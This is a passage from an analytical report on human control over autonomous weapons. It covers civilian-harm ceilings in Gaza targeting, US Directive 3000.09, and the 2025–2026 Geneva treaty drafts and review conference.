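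Settings made in advance can also govern people. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, on the early weeks of the war in Gaza, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Two of them said the army accepted in advance the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas fighter marked by Lavender, a program that rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group. For a senior commander, the figure could exceed 100. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target.

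*The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 authorized mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilians. In earlier wars in Gaza, it wrote, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and had sometimes accepted a risk to as many as five. It also reported that the army later tightened the limits.

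The army rejected important parts of these accounts. It said it does not use an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorists, that its databases only help analysts, and that its procedures require an assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target. It acknowledged to the *Times* that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October, but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. The orders remain secret, so outsiders cannot check either side's account against them.

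People approved the targets and aircrews released the bombs, so no autonomous weapon was involved. The case matters here because a standing permission can displace judgement even when people make every decision. The legal test is whether the expected deaths are excessive compared with the advantage of the particular attack. An officer with a ceiling of 20 can end up checking only whether the estimate is below 20. An attack on one junior fighter that was expected to kill 18 neighbours would then pass, although an officer given no ceiling might have refused it at once.

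Schmitt and Thurnher's proposal for autonomous weapons, described earlier, uses the same kind of ceiling, and a machine cannot refuse a strike that falls under its ceiling but seems wrong. Armies could count how often officers turn down strikes that a ceiling would allow. If officers hardly ever do, the ceiling has replaced their judgement.

### What is missing from the record

Secrecy affects nearly every case here, so outsiders can learn what went wrong but not exactly what the settings were. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, and the US Navy removed the names of those responsible from the *Gettysburg* report. No navy publishes its doctrine statements, because an enemy who read them could fly just outside the conditions they set.

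Except for Patriot in 2003, the totals needed to calculate error rates are also missing. Judging Auto-Special would require knowing how many hours ships had spent in it, how many objects met the conditions and how often a person intervened. Even a perfect record may prove little if it is short, for the same reason that a recogniser needs thousands of trials without a mistake to show that its error rate is low.

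A list of incidents makes these weapons look worse than they are, because there are no inquiries or news stories about the thousands of hours in which a system correctly held its fire. But the record is also biased in the other direction, because it can miss failures that nobody was able to investigate. The victims in the best-documented cases were allied aircrew, whose governments had the wreckage, the flight recorder and access to witnesses from both forces. If a munition killed civilians in contested territory, there might be no recorder and no investigator, and the force that launched it might never know.

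Armed forces could release some of the missing figures without revealing any settings. They could publish yearly totals of hours in automatic mode, engagements, human vetoes and confirmed errors, along with near misses such as the third jet that the *Gettysburg* targeted. Civil aviation has collected reports of near misses for decades because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

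## What states and treaty drafts say about control in advance

The United States, Australia and official advisers in the Netherlands all accept that people can sometimes exercise control over a weapon before they activate it, but they differ over what people must have decided by then. The 128 states party to the 1980 treaty on conventional weapons spent three years in Geneva trying to agree on when control in advance is enough.

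### The American directive

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have said that the appropriate level depends on the weapon, the setting and the task. A commander may therefore be able to exercise all of the required judgment before launch, by deciding where and when to send the weapon and what to send it against.

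The directive also requires testing to show that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time frame and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A munition that has lost its link cannot get input, so it must stop when its time runs out or when it reaches the edge of its area. The directive sets no maximum for the time or the area. A commander who intended a nine-day search of a whole province would comply with this rule as long as the weapon stopped on the ninth day and stayed inside the province.

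The rule on lost communications, which dates from the 2012 version, applies only to semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators are supposed to choose the targets anyway. If such a weapon loses its link, it may attack only targets that its operator had already selected. For example, a drone whose operator has marked one tank may finish that attack, but it may not look for a second tank. A weapon that the Pentagon has approved as autonomous may go on selecting targets without a link, because officials approved it to do that.

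The main safeguard for these weapons is approval by senior defence officials, who must review most of them before formal development and again before the forces field them. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships are exempt. Scharre (2023), who annotated the new version, notes that it adds a working group on autonomous weapons and makes many small changes of wording. Like the legal reviews described earlier, this approval cannot replace the commander's judgement about a particular mission.

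The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that in March 2026 the US delegation in Geneva refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The delegation argued that existing law does not require stricter standards and that such standards could restrict legitimate military capabilities. Good faith depends mostly on what the commander honestly believed. A commander who sincerely believed a valley was empty because of a week-old photograph would have acted in good faith, so the protection of anyone living there would depend on how much "care" requires.

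### Control spread over many people

Australia described its System of Control, which Devitt later used as a case study, in a 2019 paper to the Geneva group. Under this system, many people build up control in layers. Lawyers set the legal framework, engineers design and test the weapon, and the forces train and certify its operators. Commanders set limits on its use, rules of engagement and targeting procedures govern the mission, and staff review the results afterwards. The layers may include a person watching the strike, but the system does not depend on one.

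This fairly describes how armed forces control most of their weapons, and it helps investigators find where a failure began. But more layers don't guarantee more control. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado had designers, trainers and rules of engagement behind it, and each left a gap that the others didn't cover.

In 2015 two Dutch advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and a committee of international lawyers, described an autonomous weapon as one that attacks targets matching predefined criteria after a human decides to deploy it, when nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. Under that definition, people can exercise control only before launch. The advisers thought this control could still be meaningful because people remain in a "wider loop", in which they choose the kinds of target, select the weapon, weigh the likely civilian harm and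 decide whether to deploy it.

However, a wider loop includes older decisions. Choosing a target type in March and estimating civilian harm on Monday both count as human control over a strike on Thursday, but only the estimate is much use to the commander in judging conditions on Thursday. Amoroso and Tamburrini rejected the Dutch view partly for this reason.

By 2021 the same two Dutch bodies had become more cautious. They recommended banning fully autonomous weapons and regulating partially autonomous ones, over which people keep enough control. The Geneva talks were moving towards the same combination.

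### The Geneva draft of December 2025

The Geneva group agreed on the basic idea of setting limits in advance before its last round of work. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* records the group's conclusion that states should limit the types of targets these weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations. From 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected proposals in a "rolling text", a draft he kept revising. The group works by consensus, so any member can block proposed wording.

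The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is the fullest statement of what such limits might look like. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) States should ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control through measures that include these:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
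- The system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter, and its users direct it only at military objects.

A radar-hunting munition that nobody can contact could meet all of these measures. Its users would fix the area, the hours and the type of radar, and a self-destruct mechanism would satisfy the fourth measure because of the words "and/or". Under the draft, control before activation can therefore be enough.

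It offers little help in deciding when. None of the measures sets a number of hours, square kilometres or strikes, and the draft introduces them with "should". A separate clause makes much the same demand as the second measure, but as a prohibition. It forbids using a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances of use. Even with tight limits on area and hours, a commander would probably break this rule by sending the munition into a busy town where nobody can anticipate who will be standing beside the radar.

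### What the machine may change by itself

The third measure matters most for a directive, because an advance authorisation means little if the machine can rewrite it. It must also be clear how much the machine may change before a human has to intervene. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) records concern about the word "significantly", which seems to allow small changes that nobody approved. By September the chair preferred "material", explaining that terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" does not seem much clearer, because an engineer might call a 300-metre extension of a munition's search immaterial even though it could bring a clinic inside the area.

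On 4 September 2026, the last day of the talks, Türkiye put its own understanding of this clause on record. According to the United Nations transcript, it takes the clause to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has previously authorised, including functions for self-protection and navigation. It also said that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of use. (Software produces these transcripts from the sound recordings. They are not official records, and they contain slips such as "loss" for LAWS, so their exact wording needs some caution.)

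Türkiye's reading makes sense for the five-goal orders in the frigate patrol. When the vessel ends its search at hour 60 and returns home, it changes its task, but people wrote that change into its orders. If it instead inferred from its observations that a second class of ship was hostile, it would be giving itself a new order.

A vague parameter can give a machine as much freedom as the power to alter a precise one. Self-protection is the difficult case. Suppose the patrol vessel's orders let it fire at one class of frigate and also "protect itself", and it fires on a fishing boat that comes too close. The patrol vessel's owners could say that a human had authorised self-protection, so the vessel had not changed its orders.

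### A formation or a class

These measures apply only to weapons that count as lethal autonomous weapon systems, which paragraph 25 of the group's final report defines. In the December draft, a weapon counted if it could identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if an operator had set the target's parameters. A careful directive therefore does not exempt a weapon from these measures.

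Later drafts added an exception for attacks in which people have determined the specific target or group of targets. This exempts ordinary fire-and-forget missiles. The exception also resembles the US category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, shows delegates debating whether to write "specific group of targets" or "group of specific targets". Bangladesh wanted the second because it makes clear that a human has determined every target in the group. Suppose a commander has seen a column of eight army lorries, and a bus joins it before the munition arrives. The bus is plainly excluded if she determined the eight specific lorries as targets, but it might count as part of the target if she determined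 "the column".

The chair kept the first wording but recorded the group's understanding that a formation the attackers have themselves identified counts as a specific group, while a class of targets from which the system chooses does not. A weapon sent against "any tank in the valley" is therefore still covered by the rules. This closes the largest loophole, though not the one in the bus example. The chair also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by calling a weapon's autonomous mode secondary.

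The exception's second weakness is the time that can pass between an operator's assessment and the attack. Ireland warned that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels. Brazil proposed an addition tying the exception to the moment and circumstances of the attack. Another delegation replied, according to a United Nations transcript, that the essential question is who determines the target, and that once people have done so, they have already made the critical judgement.

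That reply works for a missile with a two-minute flight, but it is much weaker for a munition that arrives two days later and has to find the formation again, because some of the vehicles may have left and others may have taken their place. The chair's statement sets no limit on how old the identification may be. Humanitarian law would still apply to a weapon that fell under the exception because of this gap, but the specific measures on area, duration and mission parameters would not. For that reason, New Zealand asked the group to read the exception narrowly.

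Delegates had also left open the more basic question of what it means to select a target. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* calls it striking that they paid this question little attention but argued for two years over whether to include the word "identify". For example, if a commander marks three tanks and the munition determines which to hit first, it is unclear whether the munition has selected a target.

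### Direct or indirect control

In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will, the chair asked delegations whether control might work in a "more indirect" manner. For the final session in 2026, he suggested wording in which human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly". The debate that followed, recorded in another United Nations transcript, is the closest states have come to arguing openly about control in advance.

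Canada supported human control before or during an attack, depending on the context. Israel said humans can exercise judgement without continuous supervision, through the system's design, its operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Bangladesh worried that indirect control could become "merely remote or procedural", and wanted human judgement to remain meaningful in relation to the circumstances in which force is applied.

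The strictest proposal, apparently from Ireland, was that people should "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Read strictly, this would rule out any weapon that nobody can contact during the operation, however good its directive. Singapore objected that the requirement was impractical because air defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat. The objection is sound for air defence, but it gives no reason to exempt a munition that searches for nine hours, since a person with a working link would have plenty of time to intervene.

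The ICRC took a more permissive position on this point than its other proposals might suggest. It agreed that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. In its view, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. A commander could do this in advance if the limits were tight enough.

The ICRC and Israel both accept that prior control can count. The sharper disagreement was over whether the limits are compulsory. The ICRC regards all the listed measures as a minimum, though their details will vary, while Canada does not see them as obligations that a state must meet in combination. Without compulsory limits, a state could satisfy the text by citing a mission plan, regardless of what the plan allowed.

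The chair changed the name of the standard from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase was easily read as meaning ongoing human control. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a force may need. Under the new wording, a software boundary can more easily count as control by itself, and human judgement can be limited to the decision to rely on it. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the same session, had urged states to attach "human" to both "control" and "judgment".

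### The last week of drafting

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft report of 7 July and a revision of 3 September. The chair circulated the revision with a day and a half of talks left. According to the UN transcript for that morning, he told delegations that he had deleted one paragraph because some states rejected the word "shall" and others feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria regretted the loss of the paragraph, which concerned manufacturing among other things.

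The group formally adopted its report on 4 September, though it had stopped the clock and actually finished in the early hours of the next day. Several parts of the text that bear on control in advance had changed since December:

| Matter | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Final session, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
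| Law that use must comply with | International law, in particular humanitarian law | The same | Humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Included | Included | Missing from the chair's suggestions, and the ICRC asked for its return |
| Restriction to military objects | Included | Absent | The ICRC asked for a stronger version |
| Ethical considerations | Commanders should have due regard for them | A human should assess them | Removed |
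| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not listed as requirements | Required | Removed |

The last row probably matters most, because someone who relies on a directive has only their knowledge of what the weapon will do, while a supervisor may still be able to stop an unpredictable weapon. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final text also no longer refers to design and development, where control in advance begins. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

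The chair's own account is more positive. When he presented the report to the committee that prepared the review conference, he said that it still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). This requirement partly overlaps with predictability. He also described the applicable law as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which may be slightly wider than humanitarian law.

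### The limits that states left out

Before the final session, the ICRC had proposed two additions. One would prohibit weapons designed or used so as to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned those mines. The prohibition would rule out directives that make a human body the target, but a weapon that recognises only tanks would still kill their crews.

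The ICRC is also concerned that police forces could use such weapons where human rights law permits force only as a last resort, and that armed groups could acquire or modify them. The UN human rights office gave a similar warning before the November conference, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

The other addition would restore the restriction to objectives that are military by nature. Advance authorisations would then not depend on facts that can change quickly, such as whether the requisitioned bus in the ICRC's example is still carrying soldiers. This is probably the proposed limit best suited to weapons that nobody can contact.

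The rule would also make autonomous weapons almost useless against insurgents, who often fight from pickup trucks and houses and own few things that are military by nature. But insurgents also tend to live among civilians, and their trucks look like everyone else's, so target profiles are least trustworthy against them.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argues in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that states have failed to deal with weapons that target people, and that the growing focus on legal compliance may downplay the wider importance of meaningful human control. Its earlier *Box IV* (2026) asked for the draft's measures on testing, training and review to become legal requirements.

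Its point about compliance reflects a difference of principle. A directive might satisfy every rule of humanitarian law and still leave a machine to kill someone whom no person had chosen. A smaller search area will not satisfy people who share Sparrow's objection that nobody has then made a decision about the life of the person killed. States that see control only as a means of obeying the law have no reason to go further once the law is met. Even so, both the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots were willing to start negotiations from the draft as it stood in the summer.

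### The review conference of November 2026

The treaty's members meet every five years to review it, and their seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a mandate to finish the negotiations within one year.

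Many states supported negotiations or binding rules, though the published totals measure different things. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of which belonged to the treaty. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon. The ICRC pointed to 163 states that had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

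The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and under the consensus rule a single objection could have blocked it. Russia had already told the preparatory committee that human control is important but that each state should decide its forms and methods. Applied to control in advance, that position would let each government judge whether its own directives were strict enough.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Members agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. A group of governmental experts has two years to develop it. According to A News, the group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol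 to the treaty.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to adopt an immediate negotiating mandate. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the issues left over from the group's last week. The new mandate is somewhat stronger than a mandate to deliberate because it requires the experts to produce an instrument, but that instrument need not be legally binding.

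States that lose patience have another option under Article 8 of the treaty. Stop Killer Robots points out that any member can propose a new protocol, and a negotiating conference must follow if a majority of at least 65 members agree. The 70 members that favour negotiations would be enough if they all agreed. The protocol could set the limits on time, area and targets that the Geneva drafts leave open, but it would bind only the states that joined it.
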